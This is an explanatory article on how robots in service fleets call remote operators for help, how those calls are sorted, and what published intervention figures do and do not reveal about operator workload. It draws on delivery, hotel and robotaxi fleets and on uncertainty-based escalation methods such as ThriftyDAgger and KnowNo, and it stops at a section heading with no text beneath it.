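# When robots in a fleet call for human help, and how alerts are sorted and affect operators' workload

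## What happens when a robot in a fleet calls for help?

Service robots carry groceries along pavements, towels to hotel rooms and stock around warehouses, mostly with nobody beside them. A company with many such robots runs them as a fleet, with shared software and a small staff. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) describes Sweden's first unaccompanied fleet. Starship Technologies, an Estonian maker of delivery robots, began running it in 2025 on the narrow pavements of Stockholm's Södermalm district.

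A robot working unaccompanied calls for help when it gets stuck or its software cannot choose a next move. A call for help, which engineers also call an escalation, is a request for a person to answer a question, guide the robot, drive it or go to it. The person who answers is called the operator, and usually sits somewhere else and takes calls from several robots. This arrangement, in which robots act alone and people step in on request or on their own initiative, is called supervised autonomy.

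Driverless taxis call for help in much the same way, and much of the careful writing on the subject is about them. Calls from smaller robots follow the same order of events and place the same demands on the operator, but most of the danger is absent. A car that stops in the wrong place can cause a collision, while a delivery robot that stops in a hotel corridor mainly causes delay.

### From trouble to resumption

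Suppose staff have lined a hotel corridor with stacked chairs. A delivery robot works out its position by comparing sensor readings with a stored map, and the readings no longer match. Roboticists call this a localisation failure. It was one of the two most common failures in mobile robots, according to Michael Sayre, chief executive of Cognicept, a Singapore company that sold remote help for robots (Demaitre, 2019, *Human in the loop key to unstructured operations, says Cognicept*). The other, he said, was a lockout, in which a robot hits something, such as a shoe lying below the sweep of its laser sensor, and its motors shut down until somebody unlocks them.

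The robot then slows and stops. A robot should make a safe stop, which road-vehicle engineers call a minimal risk condition, when it cannot continue and no help has come. The hotel robot can usually stop safely by the wall, but not across a lift doorway or halfway over a crossing. The problem is worse on roads. In many of the driverless-car incidents that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews, police or fire crews had to contact the company's remote staff or disable the car by hand.

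Even so, a robot normally stops before it asks for help. In *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) studied control centres for automated vehicles on behalf of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Developers told them that, so far, vehicles are at a complete halt when remote help starts and when it finishes. They point out that a lorry at motorway speed could not safely work this way. A robot moving at walking pace can nearly always stop safely, so its operator has time to look before answering.

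The robot then sends its request, with camera views, its position and any error codes. If every operator is busy, the request waits. Triage means deciding which waiting requests get attention first and which get none. Rudin and colleagues describe two ways of sharing out the work. Under assignment, each operator looks after a fixed set of vehicles and keeps track of them all. Under a queue, the next free operator takes the next call, whichever vehicle it comes from. With assignment, the operator already has some idea of what the robot was doing, but one person can be overloaded while a colleague sits idle. A queue evens out the load, but operators take most calls without that background. Some centres could mix the two, with a small team sharing a queue for its own group of vehicles.

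A cold start matters because the operator has to understand the scene before doing anything useful. Human-factors researchers use "situation awareness" to mean a person's understanding of what is happening around a robot and what will happen next. A porter in the corridor would see the chairs at once, but the operator has a camera picture and a map that don't match, and must work out which way the robot is facing, whether anyone is close by, and whether the obstruction is likely to move.

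The operator can quickly help the lost hotel robot by lining up its sensor readings with the map. Once its position is restored, the robot continues to the sixth floor. The operator then writes up the incident, and engineers later learn from these reports that the wedding chairs are a recurring problem.

### Kinds of help, from a click to a site visit

In the simplest case, the operator only confirms something, such as that an object is an empty bag and the robot can drive on. Choosing between options, such as two routes the software proposes around an obstacle, takes a little more thought. Rudin and colleagues classify both as "approval" because the software has already generated the possible actions and the person only selects.

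Drawing a path is more work for the operator, who now has to supply the answer. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports that in current driverless cars, the operator places waypoints with a mouse and keyboard, and the car drives itself between them. Correcting a lost robot's position is similar. The machine must still carry out the instruction safely, or refuse it if it cannot.

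All of this is remote assistance, meaning advice or confirmation given to a robot that keeps control of its own movement. In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's movement remotely. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, found writers using "teleoperation" both for direct driving and for remote work of every kind, and the main engineering standard for automated driving, SAE J3016, avoids the word for that reason. The distinction matters because the two jobs place very different demands on the operator. An operator who has placed three waypoints can turn to another call while the robot follows them, but one steering with a joystick cannot look away and needs a video link with little delay.

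It is harder to establish how long an operator steers a robot during a takeover. InOrbit, which sells fleet-management software, says on a sales page that takeovers usually last just a few seconds. The page gives no data, though the claim is believable for steering a robot around a chair.

The last option is to send someone to the robot, because a remote operator can't free a wheel from a drain or set a fallen robot upright. A site visit can be quick in a hotel, where the front desk is a lift ride away, but slow for a pavement robot two kilometres from the depot.

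This ordering mainly reflects the physical effort of responding. A yes or no takes one click, but even for this smallest request, the operator must look at the picture and understand it first to avoid guessing.

Operators sometimes intervene without being called, for example by ordering a vehicle to stop or closing a street to the whole fleet. Rudin and colleagues note that a separate team may handle these interventions, because someone has to spot the need without a prompt from a vehicle.

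### Watching screens and waiting for calls

Operators can either watch the robots continuously and take over when they see trouble coming, or do something else until a call arrives. Satyandra Gupta, a roboticist then at the University of Maryland, called the second style "human-on-call" in Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015). His students were building a robot that picked parts out of mixed bins and called a remote operator when it was not sure of getting the right one. Gupta argued that this made economic sense because a person on call can serve several robots, and a short answer before a mistake costs far less than restarting a jammed production line after it.

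The argument holds only if the robot calls when it should. If it needs help and doesn't ask, which is known as a missed call, an on-call operator learns of the problem late, perhaps from an angry customer. An operator who was watching the robot might have caught it sooner. But *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) treats it as an open question whether watching an entire fleet gives an operator enough awareness to step in. In practice, operators combine the two approaches, using a dashboard to watch the fleet and a queue to handle calls.

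### Cognicept's support centre

Cognicept's only business was answering calls for help from robots that other companies had built. Its first customer was Savioke, a Californian firm whose Relay robots deliver items to hotel rooms. According to Communications of the ACM's *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop* (2019), Cognicept covered all 60 of Savioke's hotel robots with a team of 14 remote operators. When an alert told them that a robot had a problem, one of them looked through the robot's cameras and either steered it clear or reset its position.

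Savioke bought the service because one robot fails too seldom to keep an operator busy, and Savioke alone did not have enough robots to fill an operator's time. The service kept operators busy by pooling several companies' fleets. Sayre hoped to cut failure rates from around 25 percent in some cases to 1 percent.

The centre had three tiers. Junior operators took most of the calls. Technical problems went up to a line manager, who had more engineering background and supervised five operators. If nobody could solve the problem remotely, the centre contacted a named person at the site, such as a hotel receptionist or a warehouse foreman. A robot that had tipped over had to go to the last tier. Sayre told Demaitre that operators did not release the lockout until they had examined all the sensor data and alerted someone.

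At a wedding, a drunk guest put a Relay robot in a lift and took it to his room to show his friends. The robot sent a series of strange error codes. The operators opened the video, saw people posing for photographs with the robot, and rang the hotel staff to go and fetch it. The robot's software had no category for theft, and no one could have worked out what was happening from the error codes alone.

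Sources disagree about where the operators worked. Communications of the ACM places the centre in Singapore, but Sayre told Demaitre that the team performing interventions was in Bangalore and the developers were in Singapore. An undated Cognicept advertisement for "Robot Pilots" also required an Indian phone number, so the operators were probably in India, at least later on. The advertised job involved correcting a robot's location, driving it through unpredictable spots, following scripts, logging each intervention, and working round-the-clock shifts six days a week. Cognicept merged with the robot maker KABAM in 2022, and Enterprise Singapore's *Upskilling for robots* traces KABAM's current operating system back to Cognicept's software.

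Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, warned that a robot company that outsources its calls for help loses direct knowledge of when its robots need it. Starship said it kept the work in-house because its operators needed specific training.

### CoBot, which asked whoever was nearby

The CoBots, wheeled office robots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, had no support centre and asked people in the building for help. They had no arms, so they needed someone to open doors, press lift buttons and pick up parcels. Their designers called this arrangement symbiotic autonomy because the robots also ran errands for those people.

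*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes an early experiment on how often it is worthwhile for a robot to ask for help. A CoBot travelled an 818-metre route through a schedule of twelve meetings. Its software estimated its chance of moving successfully, which was lower when its guesses about its own position were widely scattered or implied different next moves. When the estimate fell below a set level, the robot asked the visitor walking with it to tap their location on a map. This cut-off is an escalation threshold, which is usually defined as the level of estimated risk or uncertainty above which a robot calls for help.

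| Rule for asking | Questions | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1,692 s |
| When both signs were present | 8 | 1,653 s |
| When either sign was present | 62 | 2,015 s |

The robot therefore did better with a few questions than with none, but worse with many. The advantage of asking a few was only 39 seconds, which is too small to rely on. The loss from asking too many was far larger, even though each question took only about eight seconds because the helper was standing next to the robot. Calling a remote operator adds a wait in the queue and time for the operator to understand the situation. When five real visitors tried a shorter schedule, four felt that the robot asked too often, although four would have used it again.

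*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes the longer exchange a robot needed to use a lift. The robot parked outside the lifts and asked a passer-by to press the button, say which lift was coming and hold the door. Inside, it asked someone to select its floor and say when they had arrived. If someone let it out on the wrong floor, the robot detected the mistake by reading a marker on the ceiling and started again. After five minutes without help, it emailed the research group. It therefore asked people nearby before people further away, the reverse of Cognicept's order.

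CoBot-2 worked two hours each weekday for two weeks and completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes. It spent 1 hour and 2 minutes of that time waiting for help with lifts and 1 hour and 18 minutes waiting for the people who had requested the tasks, for instance to load a parcel or confirm that it could leave. Waiting for help took about a quarter of its working time, even though the building was full of computer scientists who were inclined to help.

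People helped the robot partly out of curiosity. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) report that the robot waited an average of one minute for help over 66 trips between floors, although their count of lift traffic had suggested five or ten minutes, because people were following it around. In a later trial, after the novelty had worn off, it waited an average of 190 seconds in the lift lobby before leaving to find someone in an office.

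The same paper includes a survey of 50 people on what would make them less willing to help. If they had left their office to help and found nobody else at the lift, 69 percent said they would help again within eight hours. The figure fell to 47 percent if someone who could have pressed the button was already there. The robot was imagined, and people may help more or less than they predict. Still, the answers suggest that an unnecessary request makes people less willing to respond to the next one.

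### Needless calls and shared attention

A paid operator cannot walk away from a robot's requests as an office worker can, so needless calls, those in situations the robot would have handled correctly alone, take up the operator's time. The usual measure of this load is utilisation, the share of an operator's time spent serving calls. Suppose one operator covers 40 robots, each robot calls once every two hours, and a call takes 90 seconds. That makes 20 calls and 30 minutes of work in each hour, a utilisation of 50 percent. If engineers make the robots more cautious and each one calls every hour, utilisation reaches 100 percent, and any cluster of calls leaves a queue that the operator has no spare time to clear. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise effectively, depends on how often the robots call and how long each call takes, but also on the operator's own state.

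Workload is the mental demand on the operator, which researchers measure by questionnaire, performance or bodily signals such as heart rate. It can be high even when utilisation is modest. Bilge Mutlu, who studies human-robot interaction at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Communications of the ACM that operators who keep switching between different types of robot risk burnout, which a count of minutes would not show. Operators can also face an alarm flood, in which alerts arrive faster than they can read and act on them, as might happen if a power cut stopped half a fleet. Alert fatigue develops more slowly. After many alerts that needed no action, the operator responds late to the next one or not at all.

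Engineers can reduce needless calls by raising the escalation threshold, but the robots will then more often fail to call when they need help, and some will drive into a kerb or a closed door. Lowering the threshold catches more of those failures but takes up operator attention that another robot in the queue may need more. A threshold that suits one robot with its own operator can therefore be wrong when forty robots share an operator.

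## How often do working fleets call, and how many robots does one person cover?

Companies seldom publish how often their robots call for help. They more often publish a measure of interventions, when a person steps in whether or not the robot asked. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food-delivery platform Baemin, has released more of these numbers than most companies, in enough detail to check them against each other.

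### Baemin's robots in Seoul

Baemin's robots deliver groceries from a company-owned B Mart store in Nonhyeon-dong, in Seoul's Gangnam District. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that the service began in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20, which work 14 hours a day within about 2.5 km of the store. According to Woowa, which runs Baemin, the robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention. Woowa also says that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, and that one remote operator now oversees more than 20 robots, up from two or three. These are all company claims, reported without the number of interventions.

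The 99.2 percent is a share of distance, but Lee's headline presents it as a share of journeys, which would be a much stronger result. If a robot drives 3.5 km for each delivery, out and back, the remaining 0.8 percent is 28 metres. An operator could steer the robot those 28 metres around a parked scooter on every trip, and the fleet would still cover 99.2 percent of its distance alone without completing one journey unaided.

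The distance figure also has almost no room left to improve. Kim Byung-oh, who heads Woowa's robotics lab, said in August that the robots already did about 99 percent of their driving themselves (전, 2026, *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*). Even if interventions per delivery halved again, the figure would barely change.

The number of robots per operator changed far more, mostly because Woowa changed the job. At launch, an operator had to watch two or three robots on a screen continuously, according to the Korean newspaper report *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026). By April 2026 one person covered more than ten, and now covers more than 20. Lee reports that the monitoring system now gives operators a task only when a robot needs help. Having operators on call saves a great deal of labour, but it makes missed calls harder to catch, and Woowa's figures do not cover missed calls.

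The whole fleet currently has 20 robots and one operator, so the ratio doesn't show whether one person could manage 40, or whether 20 is already uncomfortable when two robots get stuck at once.

Operators probably intervene about thirteen times as often each month as they did at launch, even though interventions per delivery fell eightfold. The fleet's monthly autonomous distance rose from 56 km at launch to more than 7,000 km, a factor of 125. The distance per order rose by 17 percent between March 2025 and October 2026, so the number of deliveries probably grew about 107-fold. Dividing that by eight gives the roughly thirteenfold rise in interventions. This estimate is crude because the 56 km leaves out any distance operators drove themselves in the first month, which may have been much of the total. But they would have to have driven more than nine-tenths of that month's distance for monthly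 interventions to have fallen since.

So one person now handles more interventions than two people did at launch and covers five times as many robots. This is plausible because the launch operators spent nearly all their time watching robots that didn't need help.

Most of the 20 robots are also standing still at any given moment. Twenty robots working 14 hours a day for 30 days make 8,400 robot-hours, so 7,000 km works out to an average of 0.8 km/h. The newest model can reach 15 km/h (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*). If the robots average 4 km/h once under way, including waits at crossings, about four are under way at a time and the other sixteen are charging, loading or waiting for an order or a customer. Even at an average of 2 km/h, only about eight would be under way. A parked robot seldom needs help, so the operator's load is closer to four robots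 than to 20, except perhaps at dinner time.

### One fleet, four measures

The same fleet can look excellent or mediocre depending on what its owner counts. This example uses a fleet of Baemin's size, with 20 robots, 7,000 km and 8,400 robot-hours a month, and one operator on duty for 420 hours. It assumes 2,000 deliveries, averaging 3.5 km each. Woowa has not said how long its interventions last or how far the robots travel during them, so the three scenarios below for how the operator might help are invented.

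In the first version, the operator steers robots past small obstacles, 10 metres at a time. A person drives 0.8 percent of the distance, or 56 km, which makes 5,600 takeovers. In each one, the operator spends a minute understanding the scene and 12 seconds steering at 3 km/h. In the second version, each takeover covers 100 metres, so there are 560, and the operator spends a minute understanding the scene and two minutes steering. In the third, the robots stop at every road crossing, six per delivery, and the operator looks at the picture for 20 seconds and confirms that the way is clear, but never steers.

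| Measure | Takeovers of 10 m | Takeovers of 100 m | Confirmations at crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance with no person driving | 99.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Interventions per delivery | 2.8 | 0.28 | 6 |
| Operator minutes per robot-hour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Operator's utilisation | 27% | 7% | 16% |
| Robots per operator | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The fleet that asks for help at crossings has a perfect score by distance, but it has the most interventions per delivery of the three and depends on a person for the most dangerous part of every trip. The first two fleets both report 99.2 percent, though one takes up four times as much of its operator's day as the other. Robots per operator is 20 for all three fleets because it measures how many people the company put on the shift, not how much work they had.

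Operator minutes per robot-hour comes closest to measuring the burden on staff, but it depends heavily on which hours are counted. If the company counts only the 1,750 hours in which robots are moving at 4 km/h, the first fleet needs 3.8 minutes per hour instead of 0.8. The measure also leaves out the time a robot waits for an answer. If a robot blocks a pavement for ten minutes before an operator responds with a five-second click, the operator's total rises by five seconds and the distance driven by a person does not change. Working out how busy an operator can be before such waits grow long is a queueing problem that requires the timing of calls as well as averages.

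To help outsiders understand its fleet, a company would have to publish at least the number of interventions per hour of driving, how long they last, and what it counts as an intervention. A confirmation click should count, since the robot could not continue without it.

### A third fewer interventions at Serve Robotics

Serve Robotics has a much larger fleet than Woowa but discloses less about it. It has deployed more than 2,000 pavement robots and claims a 99.8 percent completion rate, according to TechDefused's *Serve Robotics reaches 2,000 delivery robots, builds largest US sidewalk fleet*. The completion rate measures whether the food arrives, and a delivery that needed five takeovers still counts as complete, so this figure cannot be compared with Baemin's 99.2 percent.

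In December 2026 Serve announced new navigation software that replaces hand-written rules with a single learned model, which uses cameras and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. The early rollout cut supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50 percent in difficult, crowded places, according to Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*. Rojas is a second-hand source and not a very careful one. According to the article's headline, remote staff steer Baemin's robots through every crosswalk, but nothing in the text supports that.

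Even if accurate, a cut of a third is hard to interpret without a starting rate. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* notes that the public record contains no rate of remote assistance for Serve's deliveries. Interventions may have fallen from three per delivery to two, or from three per hundred deliveries to two.

If each robot needs a third less help per hour, and each intervention takes as long as before, the same operators could cover 50 percent more robots. But Serve may be counting interventions per kilometre or per delivery. A robot that moves 50 percent faster and needs a third fewer interventions per kilometre would call for help as often per hour as the old one did. The robots are faster only in crowded places, so the extra speed probably doesn't cancel out the drop in interventions across the whole fleet, but Rojas's account of the announcement doesn't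 show how much the operators' workload fell.

Serve Robotics announced in 2022 that its robots could "operate routinely without human intervention". On its website, the company now says they navigate "primarily on their own", with trained remote operators available to step in for safety. Neither statement specifies how often the robots call for help, and both could fit a robot that calls once a week or every hour.

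Intervention rates may keep falling. Coco, another delivery robot company, is developing software that learns from each time a person takes control, according to its *Scaling physical AI for sidewalk autonomy*. If this works, the robots will handle the most common problems alone, and a larger share of the problems that reach operators will be unusual. The average call may then take longer, so halving the number of interventions may not halve the work.

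### The people outside the control room

All of these measures cover people at screens, but some fleets also have people on the street. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks walking beside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. They found field operators following the robots on foot, usually in casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd. The operators used smartphones and controllers to adjust routes and speeds and deal with faults. In the morning they drove the robots by hand to their waiting positions. When a customer came down to collect an order, they hid in nearby buildings and came out only if the customer was struggling. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy".

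Their companion paper on the method, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), describes the scale of the two operations. In the first district, a crowded business area, two to five robots usually ran at once while a company employee monitored them from a distance. An employee also had to move each order from an indoor robot to an outdoor one. In the second district, on the edge of the city, the researchers saw six to eight robots at their docks and two to six running at any one time, although *Is Robot Labor Labor?* puts the number serving the district at more than 20. Here too, dividing the size of the fleet by the number of staff would have overstated how many robots each person covered.

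Cheon and Shin's fieldwork shows that an attendant on the street can keep a robot out of the remote intervention count. If an attendant nudges a robot off a kerb before it gets stuck, the robot doesn't call for help, and a company that counts only remote interventions could report a low figure. But the fieldwork is not evidence that anyone walks behind the Baemin robots in Woowa's figures. Cheon and Shin do not name the companies, and neither site resembles Baemin's service. The robots they followed collected orders from 15 shops and restaurants between nine and four on weekdays, in government-backed trials, whereas Baemin's leave from the company's own store and work 14 hours a day.

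Shop employees also had new work. A café owner told Cheon and Shin that delivery riders come in to collect orders, but with a robot the owner had to carry the order outside and load it. Staff entered preparation times and confirmed deliveries in an app separate from their till. If an order was too big for one robot, they split it and summoned another with an "SOS" button. If they were slow to open the lid, the app beeped repeatedly and the platform could call the shop automatically. One worker, alone at the counter, could not keep up with the alerts. An operator-to-robot ratio doesn't count any of this time, since the shop pays for it.

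Woowa avoids part of the problem for now because its robots load at its own store. Kim told 전 that the company is testing how the service would affect restaurant owners before extending it to them, and that a service that gives owners new work is hardly a good one. Customers already have to come down to the ground floor, which Kim admitted puts some of them off. Woowa is now considering deliveries to individual doors, which would spare customers the trip but send robots into lifts and corridors, where new problems will cause them to call for help.

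Passers-by also help stuck robots. Rojas mentions research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot. Each rescue prevents a call to the operator or ends one early, and the company may never learn of it.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 cars per assistant, twice Baemin's ratio. The 3,000 includes cars that are parked, charging or under repair, so the number of moving cars per assistant is lower.

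Staffing one seat around the clock takes about four people, so having 70 assistants on duty implies employing about 280. The same adjustment improves older figures, such as Cognicept's 14 operators for 60 hotel robots. That is about four robots per operator, but if the operators worked in shifts around the clock, only three or four were on duty at once, each covering 15 to 20 robots.

Waymo's assistants also only advise the car, while many robot operators steer as well and so cannot serve as many machines. But a small robot can usually wait longer for help than a taxi stopped in traffic with a passenger inside. Because these differences have opposite effects on how many robots one person can cover, a hotel or pavement-robot company has little reason to plan its staffing around one person for 43. The ratio also leaves out the crews who drive to stranded cars, and their equivalents in a robot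 fleet may do a large part of the work.

How often those 70 people step in is unknown. Senator Edward J. Markey put 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They disclosed more about other matters, including the delay on their video links and what a car does with bad advice. Tesla volunteered that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, and Waymo said that half of its assistants work overseas.

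Markey's office does not give the companies' reasons for refusing. One may be commercial secrecy, since a competitor who knew the rate could estimate what each ride costs in labour. A high rate would also embarrass a company that promotes its cars as autonomous. A more legitimate reason is that the seven companies might not count the same things. Motional, for example, typically has a person in the car, who may deal with problems that would otherwise go to remote staff. A company whose cars ask for many quick confirmations would also look worse than one whose cars ask rarely but then need ten minutes of help.

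Companies could meet the last objection by publishing a definition and a duration along with the rate. It is a weak reason to publish nothing, particularly as all seven companies assured Senator Markey that their cars can perform every driving task safely without remote help. Markey is a critic of the industry, and his office draws the harshest conclusion available, that the cars still "rely heavily" on people. Without the rates, nobody outside the companies can show whether he is right.

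### Legal limits on robots per operator

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office, so each company decides how many vehicles one assistant may cover.

Trial guidelines that China's Ministry of Transport published in December 2023 call for at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. Waymo's number of taxis per operator would be about fourteen times that limit. The guidelines concern road vehicles that carry passengers or freight, and a ratio chosen for a car at 50 km/h would be very cautious for a cleaning robot in a locked supermarket.

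South Korea regulates outdoor robots partly by weight. Ko reports that the safety certification standards single out robots over 100 kg, and that Woowa's latest model weighs slightly less. Regulating weight is sensible because it affects how badly a robot can hurt someone, but it doesn't affect whether anyone is free to help when the robot gets stuck.

A fixed ratio of operators to robots is easy to inspect and would prevent the most reckless understaffing. But it treats a robot that calls twice a day like one that calls twice an hour, so a company that improves its robots still needs just as many operators. A limit on how long a robot may wait for an answer would better address the concerns of a pedestrian whose path is blocked, though an inspector would need the company's call records to enforce it. The choice of rule would greatly affect how many operators Woowa needs. Kim expects the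 business to turn a healthy profit once it can run 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide. That would require 100 to 150 operators on duty at one for every 20 robots, or about 700 to 1,000 at one for every three, the ratio in the Chinese taxi guidelines.

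## How can a robot tell that it needs help?

How often a fleet calls for help depends on the tests in each robot's software. Some tests are rules that an engineer writes, such as a time limit. Others use a trained model to estimate how likely the robot is to fail.

### Fixed rules

The simplest rule is a no-progress timer. The robot calls for help if its distance from its goal has not shrunk for, say, 30 seconds. The timer works whatever the cause, whether a parked scooter, a crowd or a wheel in a gutter. A 30-second timer makes a robot call unnecessarily at a long red light, but a three-minute timer lets a robot wedged in a doorway block it for three minutes before calling. The CoBots' five-minute wait at a lift was tolerable in an office building but would not be on a busy pavement.

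A robot can call for help when its sensor readings stop matching its map, usually before it has driven anywhere wrong. This test fails where two places look alike. If a hotel robot leaves the lift on the fifth floor instead of the sixth and the corridors are identical, its readings will still match the sixth-floor map, so the test will miss the error.

Hardware faults seldom cause needless calls, since a robot with locked motors or a failed laser sensor cannot continue without help. Engineers can also list places, such as road crossings, where the robot must always stop and ask. The list guards against some of the worst accidents without any estimate of risk, but in most of the resulting calls the operator only has to confirm that the road is clear. The list also goes out of date as new hazards appear, such as roadworks.

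Rules are easy to inspect because an engineer can see which ones fired after an incident. But they cover only problems that somebody foresaw, and many react after the damage is done. The production line jam that Gupta described in Robohub can start when a robot arm bumps a part that has shifted from its expected position, and a rule based on a timer would give no warning before the bump.

### Disagreement between models, and novelty

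A neural network produces an output for any input, even one unlike its training data, and the output alone doesn't show whether it is a guess. Engineers can detect some of these guesses by training several copies of the network, called an ensemble, each on a slightly different random sample of the same examples. The copies mostly agree in situations similar to those examples, but their outputs scatter in unfamiliar ones, where their training gives them no common answer. If five copies of a steering network all output a left turn of two or three degrees, the robot can carry on. If two output a sharp left turn, two a right turn and one no turn, it should probably call for help.

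Ensembles take a lot of computation because the robot has to run every copy. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, left them out of their tests at the Toyota Research Institute for this reason, and because random network distillation, which takes less computation, had outperformed them in earlier work. This method needs only two networks. Engineers give one network random weights and freeze it, then train the other to reproduce its outputs on familiar data. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar data, so the size of the error measures how novel the situation is.

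However, novelty is an unreliable sign that a robot needs help. A robot may cross an unfamiliar carpet without difficulty, then get stuck in a doorway it has passed through a thousand times because there are only two centimetres to spare on each side. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combined two signals. An ensemble measured novelty, and a separate network used records of earlier attempts to estimate the robot's chance of reaching its goal from where it was. The robot called for help if novelty was too high or the chance of success was too low.

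The user chose the share of moments at which the robot could ask for help, and the software set the thresholds to match. In the experiments this share was 1 percent, so the software set each threshold at the level that only 1 percent of past moments had exceeded. The conditions for returning control to the robot were stricter than those for calling a person. The estimated risk had to fall below its past median, and the robot's proposed action had to be close to the person's. Without these stricter conditions, control could switch back and forth between the robot and the person.

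Researchers used ThriftyDAgger, which decides when to call for help from a novelty signal and a risk signal, to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The trained robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when the researchers removed either signal. When a person answered its calls for help, it succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 of 20 without the novelty signal and 18 of 20 without the risk signal.

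Ten people then each supervised three simulated arms while playing a card-matching game between calls for help. With ThriftyDAgger, they intervened 7.9 times per session on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With LazyDAgger, an earlier method, they intervened 10 times and the robots completed 5.1. The participants also matched more pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, 33 against 21. These results are encouraging, but the study was small and covered only one simulated task. Fleet-DAgger later addressed which waiting robot to help first.

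A budget suits a company with a fixed number of operators, but it sets how often robots call regardless of how often they need help. If the software keeps resetting the thresholds from recent experience, a fleet of excellent robots and a fleet of bad ones will both call for help in their worst 1 percent of moments. Robots can also call more often than the budget suggests. Hoque and colleagues applied the 1 percent to each signal separately and measured 1.15 percent for novelty and 0.79 percent for risk, so an operator who had agreed to 1 percent would have received nearly twice that.

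### KnowNo: ask when more than one action remains

It would be more useful to choose an acceptable error rate and let that determine the number of calls for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) did this for robots that use a large language model to plan their next step. Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

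Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers this multiple-choice question, and the software reads the probability it gives each letter. It might give 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal one and 0.10 to the other options combined.

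Language models are often overconfident, so the robot cannot treat 0.55 as the true probability that a step is correct. To check how reliable such numbers are, the researchers collected a calibration set of 400 example situations and labelled the correct step in each. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, and a probability of 0.2 gives a score of 0.8, so high scores mark the situations the model handled badly.

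The user then chooses an error rate, ε, and sorts the N scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 examples and an error rate of 15 percent, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so the cut-off is the 341st score. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

Both bowls pass, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the model had given 0.90 to the plastic bowl and 0.05 to the metal one, only the plastic bowl would have passed and the robot would have gone ahead without asking. The robot also asks for help when no option passes.

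If the new situation comes from the same population as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 401. The correct option is in the set whenever that score is no higher than the 341st of the original scores, and the chance of this is at least 341 in 401, or just over 85 percent. This holds even if the language model is poor. The robot takes the option if it is the only one in the set, and the person picks the correct one if there are several.

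An unlucky sample of 400 could produce a cut-off that is too lenient, so Ren and colleagues tightened it until the target rate would hold for 99 percent of possible calibration sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by the correct step with the lowest confidence score, because one bad step can spoil the task.

In tests of KnowNo on real robots, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's partly hidden preferences, and a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed ambiguous instructions.

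| Task and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Food sorting, no help | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | never |

A simpler method, which added options until their raw probabilities reached a chosen total, needed help in 72 percent of sorting steps and 81 percent of kitchen trials to match KnowNo's planning success. Calibration therefore avoided many requests for help, but a robot that asks in two trials out of three still needs an operator almost to itself. These rates are a poor guide to how often robots in a working fleet would ask, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous instructions, while a hotel robot is usually given a room number.

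The number of calls also depends on the quality of the model. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model biased towards the last two letters, KnowNo still met its 85 percent target for planning, but the help rate rose from 67 to 86 percent. The guarantee still holds with a poor model because the robot calls more often, which gives the operator more work.

### When the guarantee weakens

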